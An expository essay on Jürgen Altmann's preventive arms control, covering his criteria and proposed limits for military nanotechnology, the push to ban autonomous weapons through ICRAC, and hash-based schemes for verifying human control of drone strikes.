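# Jürgen Altmann's preventive arms control: from military nanotechnology to autonomous weapons

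## Why limit a weapon before it exists

Preventive arms control means agreeing to limit a military technology before any country deploys it, if possible while engineers are still developing it. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann has spent much of his career on the idea. In the early 2000s he applied it to nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. He proposed that states ban or restrict weapons that mostly did not exist yet, including insect-sized armed robots and combat vehicles that choose their own targets. He later co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack.

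His older work comes up in debates about military AI because of that second career. In *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control*, Altmann (2026) counts AI among the technologies that need early scrutiny, because it can leave commanders far less time to recognise an attack and respond. Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler, in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle* (the German for "preventive arms control"), observed that the automation of war had made people want preventive limits but had not yet led to any.

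### Arms control and stability

Arms control means mutual limits on weapons and armed forces. States need it because of what political scientists call the security dilemma. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each one arms for its own defence, which threatens its neighbours and leads them to arm in turn, leaving all of them less secure. For Altmann, the goals of arms control are to prevent war, to limit the damage if war comes anyway, and to save money. These goals can conflict, and he puts preventing war first.

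Such a treaty also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. Satellites can count missile silos, and inspectors can visit barracks and factories. Altmann (2017) describes another dilemma in *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*. Without reliable checks, each side suspects the others of cheating and so has a motive to cheat itself. But an inspector who sees enough to be sure may also see weak points that an enemy could use in a surprise attack.

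Altmann judges a new weapon mainly by its effect on stability. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), he calls a military situation stable if neither side can expect to succeed by starting a war. Crisis stability, the short-term version, means that neither side gains by striking first when relations worsen.

The arrival of long-range missiles in the late 1950s shows what happens when crisis stability is missing. Mark Gubrud, then in the physics department of the University of Maryland, recalls the episode in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). American planners had to assume that a war would open with missile strikes on their air bases. With only minutes of warning, perhaps no bomber would get off the ground. A country that could lose its bombers by waiting has a strong reason to attack on an ambiguous signal. The other side can work this out and has the same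 reason to hurry, so a war can start even if neither government wants one.

### The case for acting early

Altmann draws his argument for prevention from the Cold War. He writes that the hydrogen bomb, the long-range ballistic missile and the missile with multiple warheads each made the military situation more dangerous, and that once the superpowers had deployed them, reductions were very hard to agree on. If states limit a weapon before it exists, they only have to agree to do without it, rather than give up something their forces already rely on.

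Gubrud had similarly argued in 1997 that states at peace can set up controls much more easily than rivals who are already in an arms race and would have to let in intrusive monitors. But he also noted that weapons programmes have natural supporters, while arms control depends on public fear of war, which is lowest just when the most progress is possible.

Another drawback of acting early is that negotiators must rely on forecasts. In his 2005 report, Altmann put most military uses of nanotechnology ten or more years away and warned that artificial intelligence and autonomous systems might advance only slowly, as they had in the past.

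States have nonetheless agreed on preventive limits a few times. The clearest case is the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Human Rights Watch, which has offered the protocol as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons, these lasers were close to full-scale production and deployment when states banned them. The protocol forbids only the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. It does not cover range-finders and other military lasers, even if they blind someone incidentally. The ban was also fairly easy to ask for, since armed forces saw little need for the weapon.

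The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in force between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) from 1972 to 2002, strictly limited missile defences, which both governments cared about much more. In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe had explained in *Scientific American* that defences could not protect a country from nuclear missiles, and that building them would only lead the other side to build more missiles. Altmann writes that such arguments played a part in the treaty. A companion agreement set moderate limits on the missiles themselves. Neither agreement stopped the move to multiple warheads, although the physicist Herbert York had warned that these were inseparable from the contest over defences. Multiple warheads are bad for crisis stability because one missile, if fired first, can destroy several of the enemy's missiles on the ground.

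The treaty held back one technology for thirty years while a closely related one went ahead. It lasted only as long as both parties wanted it, and the United States withdrew in 2002. In 2025 President Trump revived the aim of defending the whole country against missiles of every kind.

Altmann finds preventive elements in about a dozen treaties, including the nuclear test bans and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, but concludes that they did not significantly slow the general race for better weapons during or after the Cold War. In the 2020 policy brief *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, he suggests that this was because states that felt threatened cared more about their own military strength than about organising security together. The treaties show that governments can stop a particular weapon, but they are weak evidence that governments can slow military technology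 as a whole.

### Nanotechnology and the alarm around 2000

Nanotechnology is the study and engineering of structures between about 0.1 and 100 nanometres in size. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre; a DNA molecule is about 2 nanometres wide and a human hair at least 50,000. Materials can behave differently at this scale. Carbon nanotubes, for example, have about a hundred times the tensile strength of steel at a sixth of its density. In *Military Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2004) expected nanotechnology to offer armed forces much smaller and faster computers, miniature sensors, lighter vehicles and autonomous systems of many sizes within ten to twenty years.

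Molecular nanotechnology is a far more radical and still hypothetical idea that the engineer K. Eric Drexler developed in the 1980s. Its central device is the assembler, a programmable molecular machine that would place building blocks one by one with atomic precision, somewhat as a living cell builds proteins from a genetic code. With the right program, an assembler could also copy itself. The copies would make more copies until there were enough, then switch to making the intended product.

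In a 1997 paper for a conference of the Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular nanotechnology, Gubrud considered how self-replicating assemblers would affect two armed rivals. He supposed that an assembler might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. Each generation a country lost would then roughly double its disadvantage. A country that started an hour late would be four generations behind and face a disadvantage of about 2⁴, or sixteen to one, until its rival began to run out of raw materials. No government could safely wait to see what the other side intended. One that knew it was weaker would be tempted to start in secret, and then to use its lead before losing it.

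The build-up would also damage crisis stability. As both sides filled the oceans and near-Earth space with weapons, opposing forces would move closer together and could hit each other faster. A surprise attack launched everywhere at once would become more and more rewarding.

Gubrud thought AI could bring about much the same situation without assemblers. His paper contains one of the earliest known uses of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", by which he meant systems, conscious or not, that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. He believed people had limited the pace of the Cold War arms race because they tire, make mistakes and resist being herded into wars. A fully automated industry would not have these limits, and since it could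 in principle build more of itself, it could also grow exponentially, though more slowly than assemblers would.

By the turn of the century, the worry had spread. The computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* in 2000 that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened the human species. In 2002 the Acronym Institute, a disarmament organisation, published a call for an "inner space" treaty to restrict artificial molecular structures, as the 1967 Outer Space Treaty had restricted weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Altmann did not find the proposal very convincing.

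Many scientists doubted that assemblers could be built. The chemist Richard Smalley wrote in *Scientific American* in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanorobots were not possible. Altmann thought assemblers deserved serious attention because nobody had shown that they would break the laws of nature, but he accepted that any discussion of them would be more speculative. He left them out of the 2005 report. That was a sound choice, since Umbrello and Baum still wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) that manufacturing with atomic precision did not exist and might not be feasible. His proposals for ordinary nanotechnology do not depend on assemblers.

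### What the United States was spending

The US government was already funding military nanotechnology research. It launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and between a quarter and a third of the funds went to the Department of Defense. The table shows the budget figures Altmann collected, in millions of dollars. The 2003 figures are appropriations, and the 2004 figures are requests.

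| Fiscal year | Whole initiative | Department of Defense | Defense share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270 | 70 | 26% |
| 2001 | 465 | 125 | 27% |
| 2002 | 697 | 224 | 32% |
| 2003 | 770 | 243 | 32% |
| 2004 | 849 | 222 | 26% |

Altmann also estimated that the United States was spending 4 to 10 times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. This estimate is much less certain. He increased a British figure of about €2.1 million for 2001 by half and assumed that France and the Netherlands spent about the same. He found no reliable information for Russia and China, so he assumed that they spent the same share of their military research budgets as Britain and France, about 0.1 per cent. With an allowance for ten to twenty other countries, the total outside the United States came to $30–40 million, against $243 million inside it. The ratio was therefore between six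 and eight to one, and he widened the range for caution. The American lead was probably real, but a large secret programme in Russia or China would not have shown up in this calculation.

### Altmann's texts and the early objections

Altmann came to the subject from work on verification. In 1988 he founded a project at the University of Bochum that tested whether acoustic, seismic and magnetic sensors could detect tanks, trucks and military aircraft, so that former enemies could monitor a peace agreement. He then studied the military uses of microsystems as part of several German projects on preventive arms control, and moved on to nanotechnology with funding from the German Foundation for Peace Research.

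He also began to write with Gubrud. In *Anticipating military nanotechnology*, Altmann and Gubrud (2004) start with the soldier that military visionaries were describing, who would carry a rifle that fires small self-guided missiles and be accompanied by flying mini-robots. They point out that nanotechnology would not make this soldier immune to ordinary explosives, let alone nuclear weapons, and conclude that all sides would be safer if states reliably and verifiably contained the more dangerous applications. The following year, the foundation published Altmann's own report, which is free to read. It is a shortened version of his book *Military Nanotechnology* (Altmann 2006) and sets out his criteria for judging a technology and the bans he derived from them.

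Matthew Sharp, who reviewed the book for the American Physical Society's newsletter *Forum on Physics & Society* (2006), called it a clear framework but noted that many people would think it impossible to develop the good technologies without the bad. Altmann partly agrees. He considers it impractical to limit military computers, because they are so similar to civilian ones, and proposes limits on particular weapons instead.

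Another objection was that the Cold War was over and there was no one left to race against. Altmann replied that the United States, Russia and China still kept and trained forces for a war with one another, and that nuclear deterrence was still in effect. He thought that even allies could be drawn into a race, because a partner's politics may change and because a country that falls behind can no longer fight alongside the leader. He found it remarkable that nobody ever suggested the United States slow down to improve co-operation.

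A second objection was that the most pressing threats came from terrorists, who sign no treaties. Altmann answered that terrorists do not develop advanced weapons, because they lack the money, engineers and test sites, and the police are after them. They would get such weapons once states had developed them and let them leak through exports and black markets, so a limit among states would also keep the weapons from terrorists. Altmann did not think export controls alone could prevent this, since the countries that run them usually want the technology for themselves.

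This reply is convincing for a guided missile a few centimetres long, but less convincing for anything a small group can make with cheap civilian tools. Altmann acknowledged in his 2017 lecture that several new technologies allow production from downloaded software in small, inconspicuous facilities.

Altmann addressed his most ambitious argument to Washington. He wrote that the United States led so far in spending that it was probably in "a virtual arms race with itself". It could, he argued, hold back on the most dangerous applications for a considerable time without facing a technological threat from others, and use that time to negotiate binding treaties. If it pressed ahead, the weapons would eventually reach its opponents. He pointed to the blinding-laser protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as signs of an American tradition of such restraint.

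The argument works only if the leading country is far ahead and expects its lead to shrink. Altmann knew that American policy at the time aimed at lasting superiority. He suggested that if the United States would not listen, other countries could prepare limitation treaties and perhaps conclude them without it, much as they had with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Those treaties would at least bind the countries that joined, and might have some political effect inside the United States.

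## How Altmann assessed military nanotechnology and chose its limits

Altmann's method has four steps. The researcher forecasts what a technology will be able to do, works out how armed forces would use it, and judges those uses by a fixed set of criteria. Finally, if the verdict is bad, the researcher designs limits and ways to check that states keep them. Ideally, governments would then negotiate a treaty.

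Altmann began collecting possible military uses of nanotechnology in 2000 and 2001. He arrived at many of them only by his own reasoning, but by the time he finished his 2006 book, the United States had announced research programmes for nearly all of them. He assessed 30 applications, from better batteries to very small nuclear weapons. He estimated their arrival in broad bands, such as five to ten years or ten to twenty, because he could not foresee every breakthrough or obstacle. He expected camouflage that changes colour with its background in five to ten years. He gave no date for a few ideas, such as a tiny fusion bomb ignited by antimatter. No known law of nature rules out such a bomb, but nobody could say whether it would ever work.

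### The ten criteria

The ten criteria come from the German projects for which Altmann had earlier studied microsystems. Götz Neuneck and Christian Mölling set them out in 2001 in the journal *Wissenschaft und Frieden*. Three concern treaties and law, three concern stability, and four concern people, the environment and society. The last four apply mainly to peacetime, because weapons are designed to endanger people in war. The table lists all ten, with the marks Altmann gave small robots.

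| Group | A new military technology should not... | Armed small robots | Unarmed small robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties and law | endanger arms control treaties, existing or planned | neutral | neutral |
| | violate the law of war | danger | neutral |
| | be useful for weapons of mass destruction | neutral | neutral |
| Stability | destabilise the military situation | danger | danger |
| | drive a technological arms race | danger | danger |
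| | spread to more countries or groups | danger | danger |
| Humans, environment and society | endanger people | neutral | neutral |
| | harm the environment or sustainable development | neutral | neutral |
| | harm society or the political system | danger | danger |
| | endanger infrastructure such as water and power | danger | danger |

A technology can also earn a positive mark. Sensors that help inspectors check a treaty, for example, improve stability.

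In his 2026 article Altmann writes that a bad mark on one criterion is enough reason to consider limits. Taken literally, this rule would cover almost all of the 30 applications in the 2006 assessment, because 25 could drive an arms race and the same 25 could spread. These include camouflage, engines and energy storage. Altmann picked out seven areas of strong concern, mostly because they also did badly on other criteria. The criteria do not include weights for the different dangers, so the final choice rests on his judgement. He also acknowledges that some of the marks are a little arbitrary.

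Altmann did not propose limits on every technology that he rated badly. Very small nuclear weapons failed six criteria, as many as armed small robots did, but they were too hypothetical for anyone to define a ban. Faster computers might let countries design new nuclear warheads without a test explosion, but Altmann had ruled out limits on computers as impractical. He hoped that the armed forces would refuse to deploy an untested warhead, in which case the existing ban on nuclear tests would be enough.

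### One case in full: small robots

Altmann uses the term "small robots" for machines that move by themselves on land, in water or in the air, as well as for insects or rats that an operator steers through electrodes in their nerves. He expected them within five to twenty years. In principle they could be smaller than a millimetre, though he warned that very small machines might move slowly, run out of power quickly and carry little.

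The second step is to ask what an army would do with them. It could send them across a border in peacetime and hide them near radars, communication centres and weapons controls. There they could spy, mark targets for other weapons, or attack on command. The other side might seal its buildings, post its own guard robots, or shoot at intruders with tiny missiles. Altmann saw no sign that defence would have the advantage, so striking first would probably remain attractive.

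Small robots do so badly on stability because a country that found one in a command bunker could hardly tell whether it was there to watch or to attack, and there might be many more. Nervous commanders would set their own systems to react fast. An accident or a false alarm could then set off a series of automatic responses that neither government wanted.

Armed robots also fail to comply with the law of war, which requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to spare anyone who is wounded or wants to surrender. Altmann thought machines would be unable to do this for at least a decade. In peacetime, a small robot could crawl under a door to eavesdrop, or inject a sleeping person with a drug, and the police might never trace its owner. Even an unarmed robot could carry poison into a waterworks.

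Altmann makes a stronger case in his text than the marks in the table suggest. He also warns that criminals could use small robots to kill, and that the robots could undermine both the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limits tanks, aircraft and other major weapons, and the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The ban defines a mine as a munition placed on, under or near the ground that explodes when a person comes close. A robot that walks to its victim could do the same job without meeting this definition.

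The fourth step was to find a limit that inspectors could check. Altmann chose mobility and size, which anyone can see from outside. A ban on autonomous small robots would not work well, because autonomy depends on software, which an owner can change after an inspection. A ban on particular chips, sensors or motors would require inspectors to take every device apart. Even a ban on armed robots would be hard to check, since a weapon on a very small machine might be visible only under a microscope.

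He then had to choose a size limit. The crewless weapons and vehicles that armed forces already had, such as torpedoes, cruise missiles and drones, were all longer than a metre, so a limit below that would not require any country to scrap existing equipment. The limit also had to be large enough for inspectors to work mostly by eye. He settled on a range of 0.2 to 0.5 metres and left the exact figure open. He proposed a general ban on smaller machines for soldiers and civilians alike, starting at the development stage. He thought the armed forces would lose little, because larger machines are better at watching from the air, clearing mines and rescuing the wounded.

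Many civilian jobs could also go to larger robots or to fixed sensors. Altmann allowed four exceptions:

- exploring the moon, planets and asteroids
- searching damaged or dangerous buildings
- inspecting narrow pipes
- surgery, the only exception that would also apply to the armed forces

Licences and technical restrictions would keep these robots from being used for other purposes. A surgical robot, for example, could be powered from outside the patient's body, which would make it useless elsewhere. Toy robots would have to be longer than about 20 centimetres and have restricted movement, sensing or autonomy. Hobbyists could not use robots below the limit that could leave the home or laboratory.

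Inspectors would visit barracks, training grounds, factories and test sites, examine the equipment and watch people use it. They would carry portable microscopes to check for robots smaller than a millimetre. They would also need access to biology laboratories, where researchers might be turning insects into weapons. These far-reaching powers would apply to many companies that had never done any military work.

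### The other limits

The table lists the remaining proposals, except those for larger uncrewed armed vehicles. The bans on sensors, metal-free arms and small missiles would also apply to civilians and take effect from the development stage.

| Technology | Proposed limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that work on their own and transmit data | Ban below 3 to 5 cm, with possible civilian exceptions | Inspections with magnifying equipment |
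| Firearms and ammunition without metal | Complete ban | Inspections of arms, factories and test sites |
| Small missiles | Ban below 0.2 to 0.5 m, except fireworks and rockets that carry a lifeline to a ship | Inspections of arms, factories and test sites |
| Implants and other body manipulation without a direct medical reason | Ten-year moratorium, which states could extend | If necessary, access to clinics, surgical records and patients, perhaps through the World Health Organization |
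| Space weapons | Complete ban, including development and testing | Radar and cameras on the ground, inspections before launch |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Keep both existing conventions and clarify that they cover nanotechnology | Existing inspections for chemical weapons, a new agreement on inspections for biological ones |

Metal-free firearms were perhaps the easiest case. Metal detectors would miss them, which would help terrorists, and Altmann saw no civilian use for them and no clear military advantage. If someone found an urgent need for them, manufacturers would have to build in metal patterns that scanners could detect.

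A limit on sensors was harder to set, because armies already scattered them on battlefields to detect vehicles and people. Those devices were many centimetres long. Much smaller ones would be difficult to find, and an army could spread them in huge numbers to guide surprise attacks. A ban below 3 to 5 centimetres would still allow the existing devices, as well as any tiny sensor inside larger equipment. A possible exception was the camera that patients swallow so a doctor can examine their intestines. It transmits over only about a metre, so it would be poor for spying.

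Altmann preferred to ban space weapons whatever their size, and to license and inspect small satellites. Small satellites could ram or sabotage other satellites, but banning them would have stopped many useful projects and left larger weapons legal.

Altmann wanted a moratorium on body manipulation because he feared that if armies gave soldiers implants to speed up their reactions, the public would get used to the idea before debating whether healthy people should have them. The reviewer Sharp complained that the book largely ignored ethical and legal concerns. The moratorium does leave the ethical question for others to answer, but the complaint is less fair about the law, since compliance with the law of war is one of the ten criteria.

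The conventions on chemical and biological weapons already banned what Altmann was worried about, but their wording left some doubt. The chemical convention covers substances that harm living things through "chemical action", and a microscopic machine that cut or heated parts of a cell might fall outside that definition. Altmann suggested that the parties issue a joint interpretation to close the gap, which would be much easier than negotiating a new treaty.

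### Limiting what inspectors can see

Most of these proposals restrict finished objects and leave the underlying technology unrestricted. Altmann explains why with a hypothetical ban on military computer chips above a certain speed. To verify it, inspectors would have to examine the inside of every military system, and no army would agree to that. Inspectors can measure a missile without examining its electronics.

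He also leaves most research unrestricted, because nobody knows at that stage what a discovery will be good for, and a ban could block medical or commercial uses. He argues that limits should start with development because a state that had developed and tested a weapon could deploy it at short notice, and its neighbours would prepare for that. He expects military research to shrink even without a ban on it, since few governments would pay for work on a weapon they could never develop. His main exception is research that might create self-copying machines, which could be impossible to contain.

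The approach is less useful when there is no visible object to inspect. A nerve poison is far smaller than a computer chip, so inspectors have to look at the laboratories and the equipment for spreading it. An implant is hidden inside the body, so checking the moratorium could require medical records.

A broader objection is that nanotechnology undermines arms control itself. It brings together several sciences, so a dangerous capability can emerge from a field that no treaty covers. The same material may have dozens of uses, many of them economically important, and a laboratory needs little equipment to start. A country might also alarm its neighbours through what its industry could make, before it had built any weapons.

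Limits on visible objects handle the problem of multiple uses well, because an inspector who finds a flying robot ten centimetres long does not need to know which science produced it or what else its materials are good for. These limits handle low entry costs much less well, because inspections work best when there are few places to visit. Altmann concedes that if cheap production in small workshops became common, even a right to inspect any place at any time might demand too much effort. The limits also do little to reassure a government that worries more about what its neighbour's factories could produce than about the weapons its neighbour already has.

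### How the proposals have aged

The first reviewers were mostly impressed. Treder (2007), in *Nanotechnology at War*, found the facts in the book "hair-raising enough without embellishment". The Foresight Institute, in *Nanotechnology in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted his review with approval but complained that the book's account of molecular nanotechnology was badly out of date. That complaint does not affect the limits described here, which concern ordinary nanotechnology. Sharp thought Altmann was sensible to avoid interfering with helpful devices and products already in use, since this made the proposals easier to accept.

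By 2014 manufacturers were producing nanomaterials by the tonne, and engineered nanoparticles were in sunscreens, paints and sports equipment. Some people had also predicted a new class of weapons that would change the balance of power, but Kosal (2014) noted in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that it "remains to be realized". Preventive limits did not cause this delay, because states had not agreed on any for nanotechnology.

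Altmann checked his own forecasts in 2017. About a third of his predicted arrival dates had been roughly right, and he pushed the others back by five to ten years. Most of the American work was still research, and the military share of the National Nanotechnology Initiative had fallen from around 30 per cent in 2008 to about 10 per cent. He saw no reason to change his assessment and kept all the proposed limits.

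For preventive arms control, forecasting a weapon too early is safer than forecasting it too late, because it leaves more time to negotiate. But governments may lose interest in a danger that never seems to arrive. One of Altmann's revised forecasts may have set the date too late. In 2017 he thought that machines would need at least two more decades before they could reliably recognise who is a lawful target. AI has advanced so quickly since then that this estimate looks much less certain.

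Small drones are a bigger problem for his proposals. Altmann set the size limit so that no army would have to give anything up, but that stopped being true within a few years. In the early 2010s British soldiers in Afghanistan were flying the Black Hornet, a reconnaissance helicopter small enough to hold in one hand. In January 2017 the US Department of Defense announced that three fighter jets had released a swarm of 103 Perdix drones, each with a wingspan of about 30 centimetres. Russia and Ukraine have since used huge numbers of small quadcopters, many made from hobby parts, to find targets, drop grenades and fly explosives into vehicles and individual soldiers. Camera drones of similar size are ordinary consumer goods.

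Many of these machines measure between 0.2 and 0.5 metres, the range that Altmann left open. A limit of 0.5 metres would ban a large part of what both armies fly in Ukraine, as well as most consumer drones. A limit of 0.2 metres would spare most of them, though not the Black Hornet. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to measure a folding drone open or closed. Either limit would now require states to give up equipment that their soldiers use, a difficulty that preventive arms control is supposed to avoid. Civilian use has also become harder to restrict. Altmann did not expect much resistance from the toy industry, but a ban would now affect a large drone market and everyone who films, surveys or inspects buildings with a small aircraft.

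A much lower size limit could still be preventive. No army is known to have armed robots the size of insects, and these would be the hardest to find and the easiest to smuggle into a building. Altmann's limit for sensors suggests that inspectors could verify a threshold of 3 to 5 centimetres. Such a ban would require little change from today's armed forces, but it would not cover the small drones that already kill people in Ukraine.

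## Autonomous weapons: from banning crewless vehicles to proving human control

Larger armed robots needed a separate rule, because size does not distinguish them from ordinary tanks and aircraft. In his 2005 report, Altmann proposed that states ban all reusable armed vehicles without a crew, on land, in water and in the air. The ban would have covered both remotely piloted drones and vehicles that choose their own targets. The United States would have had to stop mounting Hellfire missiles on its Predator drones, but most other countries had neither kind of vehicle to give up.

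### Why the ban covered remotely controlled vehicles

Altmann wrote "without crew" instead of "autonomous" for two reasons. A country could deploy large numbers of remotely controlled vehicles and later switch them to autonomous operation in secret. Inspectors can also see a machine gun, a bomb bay or a missing cockpit from a few metres away, but they would find it very hard to tell from the outside whether a human or a computer decides when a vehicle fires.

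The word "reusable" kept cruise missiles, which many armed forces already had, out of the ban. This has since become a large gap, because the 2005 wording would also exclude drones that fly only once, such as the explosive quadcopters that dive into their targets in Ukraine. In 2013 Altmann closed the gap by including vehicles that are themselves weapons, with exceptions for existing types such as cruise missiles and torpedoes.

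The ban would have affected civilians very little, since they have almost no use for armed robots. Police could have kept the remote-controlled machines that shoot at suspected bombs. Armies could have kept robotic lorries and other unarmed vehicles, but Altmann wanted to limit their numbers because someone could later fit them with guns.

He also prepared weaker demands in case states refused. One relied on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty), which had capped tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters since 1990. Its definitions do not mention a crew, so a robotic tank would count towards a state's limit like any other. But a light combat robot with a gun smaller than 75 millimetres could fall outside the definitions, and armies could then build them without limit. Altmann wanted new categories to close such loopholes. The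 definition of combat aircraft, by contrast, set no minimum size. Read literally, it required a state at its limit to scrap a fighter jet for every small armed drone it added.

The other main fallback was to require a human decision on every use of a weapon, with a soldier choosing the target and ordering the shot by remote control. Altmann thought checking this rule in advance was "practically not feasible", but he did not see this as a strong objection. Nobody can check in advance whether soldiers will spare civilians either, and investigators judge most violations of the law of war after they happen.

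### The legal argument

One of Altmann's two main arguments for keeping this decision with a human is legal. He argues that machines cannot yet follow the law of war, because telling soldiers from civilians takes roughly human intelligence.

This argument no longer holds if machines become good enough. In the 2010 interview *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, Altmann conceded that if robots consistently did better than humans, one could argue that the law of war would even require replacing human soldiers. He added that AI at or beyond the human level could endanger humanity in ways far beyond war, and that this might justify a general ban on developing it.

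Altmann's 2005 forecast that machines would fall short for at least a decade proved correct. His 2017 forecast extends to at least 2037 and is harder to judge. In 2010 he based his pessimism partly on fifty years of slow progress in AI, but progress is no longer slow. Even so, GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, finds in a recent analysis that AI cannot yet fully replicate the judgement of trained professionals.

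The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, describes an attack on a school that had been open for more than ten years. The targeting algorithm lacked this information, and the people involved deferred to the algorithm. Better image recognition would not necessarily have prevented the mistake, since a machine can recognise a building correctly and still have the wrong data about who uses it. But the case is also a problem for the legal argument, which assumes that a human making the decision will notice what the machine has missed.

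### The stability argument

Altmann's other argument concerns speed and would apply even to machines that never mistook a civilian for a soldier. He sketched it in 2005 and later developed it with the political scientist Frank Sauer. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) begins with the delay in remote control. The signal can take up to a few seconds, and the operator may need minutes to think. Against an enemy whose weapons react immediately, a remotely controlled drone could be lost before it fires. Each side therefore has a reason to remove the human, even if it would rather not. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, but conceded that a less scrupulous competitor might make this policy hard to sustain.

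Suppose the swarms of two such forces patrol close together during a political crisis. Each could destroy much of the other by firing first, and the software has a fraction of a second to classify a flash as a rocket or a reflection of the sun. If one swarm fires by mistake, the other fires back, and the two countries may be at war before anyone has looked at the evidence. Engineers cannot test for this beforehand, because neither side can run exercises with the other's software.

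Commercial programs have already behaved similarly. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Automated trading played an essential part in the sudden crash on the New York Stock Exchange in May 2010, which ended when safeguards set up by the authorities suspended trading, but no authority can suspend a war in this way. In the Cold War, people prevented disaster. Early-warning systems several times reported nuclear attacks that turned out to be sunlight on clouds or a training tape, and officers usually had at least ten minutes to check.

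Altmann and Sauer add that swarms would make a deliberate first strike more tempting. They could be cheap, they put no soldiers at risk, and they are hard to stop when they attack from many directions. Even small drones could damage the antennas and sensors that a country needs to control its nuclear weapons. Even if a government doubted that such an attack would work, its ability to try one might make its rival nervous.

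The main objection is that armies also want to keep control. Commanders have to fear that autonomous weapons will destroy friendly forces before anyone can intervene, so they have good reason to keep a human as a fail-safe. Altmann and Sauer mention this incentive. It makes full automation less certain but does not remove the pressure from a faster rival. If two rival governments would both prefer to keep humans in control but neither trusts the other to do so, a treaty could help them both.

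The stability argument also applies only when both sides have autonomous weapons, so it is no reason to stop a strong army from using them against a weak one that has none. If the danger comes from opposing swarms meeting in a crisis, states could perhaps agree only to keep them apart, or to forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer doubt that states would accept such limits, because states would lose too much military capability. But that objection applies even more to the complete ban they prefer, under which states would give up more. Their better objection is that the narrower agreement would leave the legal and ethical problems unsolved.

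### ICRAC and the narrower demand

In September 2009, Altmann, the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) at a meeting in Sheffield. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) asked governments to discuss a ban on autonomous weapons and limits on the range and armament of remotely controlled ones. These two measures replaced the single ban Altmann had proposed in 2005.

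A year later the group held a workshop in Berlin, where most participants endorsed a longer statement. The 21 signers wanted to ban autonomous weapons and to limit the number, range, payload and endurance of remotely controlled ones. They also wanted to restrict armed robots below a minimum size, as Altmann had proposed in his work on nanotechnology. They accepted that human control might make armed robots less effective against each other, and welcomed this. Some participants disagreed with the text or with the ethics and political strategy behind it. Altmann signed, although he still preferred to ban remotely controlled weapons too.

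Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013), in *Armed military robots*, describe how a larger campaign grew out of this work. Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012, several organisations agreed that October to campaign for a treaty, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013. In his own article for the journal special issue that this paper introduces, Altmann still called a ban on all new armed uncrewed vehicles the best solution, but he did not expect the United States, Britain or Israel to accept it soon. As an alternative, he proposed banning autonomous attack and setting numerical limits, modelled on the CFE Treaty, on remotely controlled vehicles. Small armed aircraft would have their own classes, divided at 100 and 1,000 kilograms.

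At that time, only four countries seemed to have deployed armed drones. Altmann counted 11 in 2017, and in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) he put the number at around 40, with about 30 countries developing or producing their own. He still thought a complete ban would be best for international security and easiest to check, but wrote that "this train has left the station".

The CFE Treaty had collapsed as well. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and the NATO members then stopped applying the treaty too. Even when it worked, it covered only Europe, while the United States and Britain were flying their armed drones in the Middle East.

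By 2024 Altmann was calling for a ban only on autonomous weapons, with an exception for close-in defences such as the American Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles. He argued that the ban could still be preventive because weapons that search an area for targets did not yet exist, apart from possible early models in Libya and Ukraine, but he warned that the chance for a preventive ban might disappear within a few years.

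The narrower demand for human control would do less for stability than a ban on crewless vehicles. Remotely controlled drones can also be cheap and put no soldiers at risk, so their owner may still gain by attacking first. In 2005 Altmann warned that a rule requiring human decisions would be difficult to uphold among large numbers of crewless vehicles that watch and threaten each other. This was one reason he wanted strict numerical limits, which his 2024 proposal lacks.

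### Checking a strike after the fact

If a treaty allows remotely controlled weapons, a legal weapon can look exactly like an illegal autonomous one. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) therefore proposed checking whether a human had ordered each attack, instead of searching weapons for autonomous software. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) explained that it might be impractical to verify a ban on the weapons themselves, but that it could well be possible to verify human control.

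Suppose an operator sees an enemy lorry on a screen and orders a drone to fire a missile at it. The check would work like this:

1. The control console saves what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The army keeps this record.
2. A tamper-proof device at the console computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes even one bit of the record, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it. The device stores the hash with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because its design would be public.
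3. A second glass box on the drone detects the launch. It stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data. The console also sends its hash and time stamp to the drone, which shows that the two were in contact. The order must come before the launch.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect these codes during regular visits or over a secure connection. The codes would be useless to an enemy who stole them.
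5. Months later, when the strike no longer affects the fighting, the organisation asks the army for the original record and computes the hash again. If it matches the stored one, nobody has changed the record since the attack.

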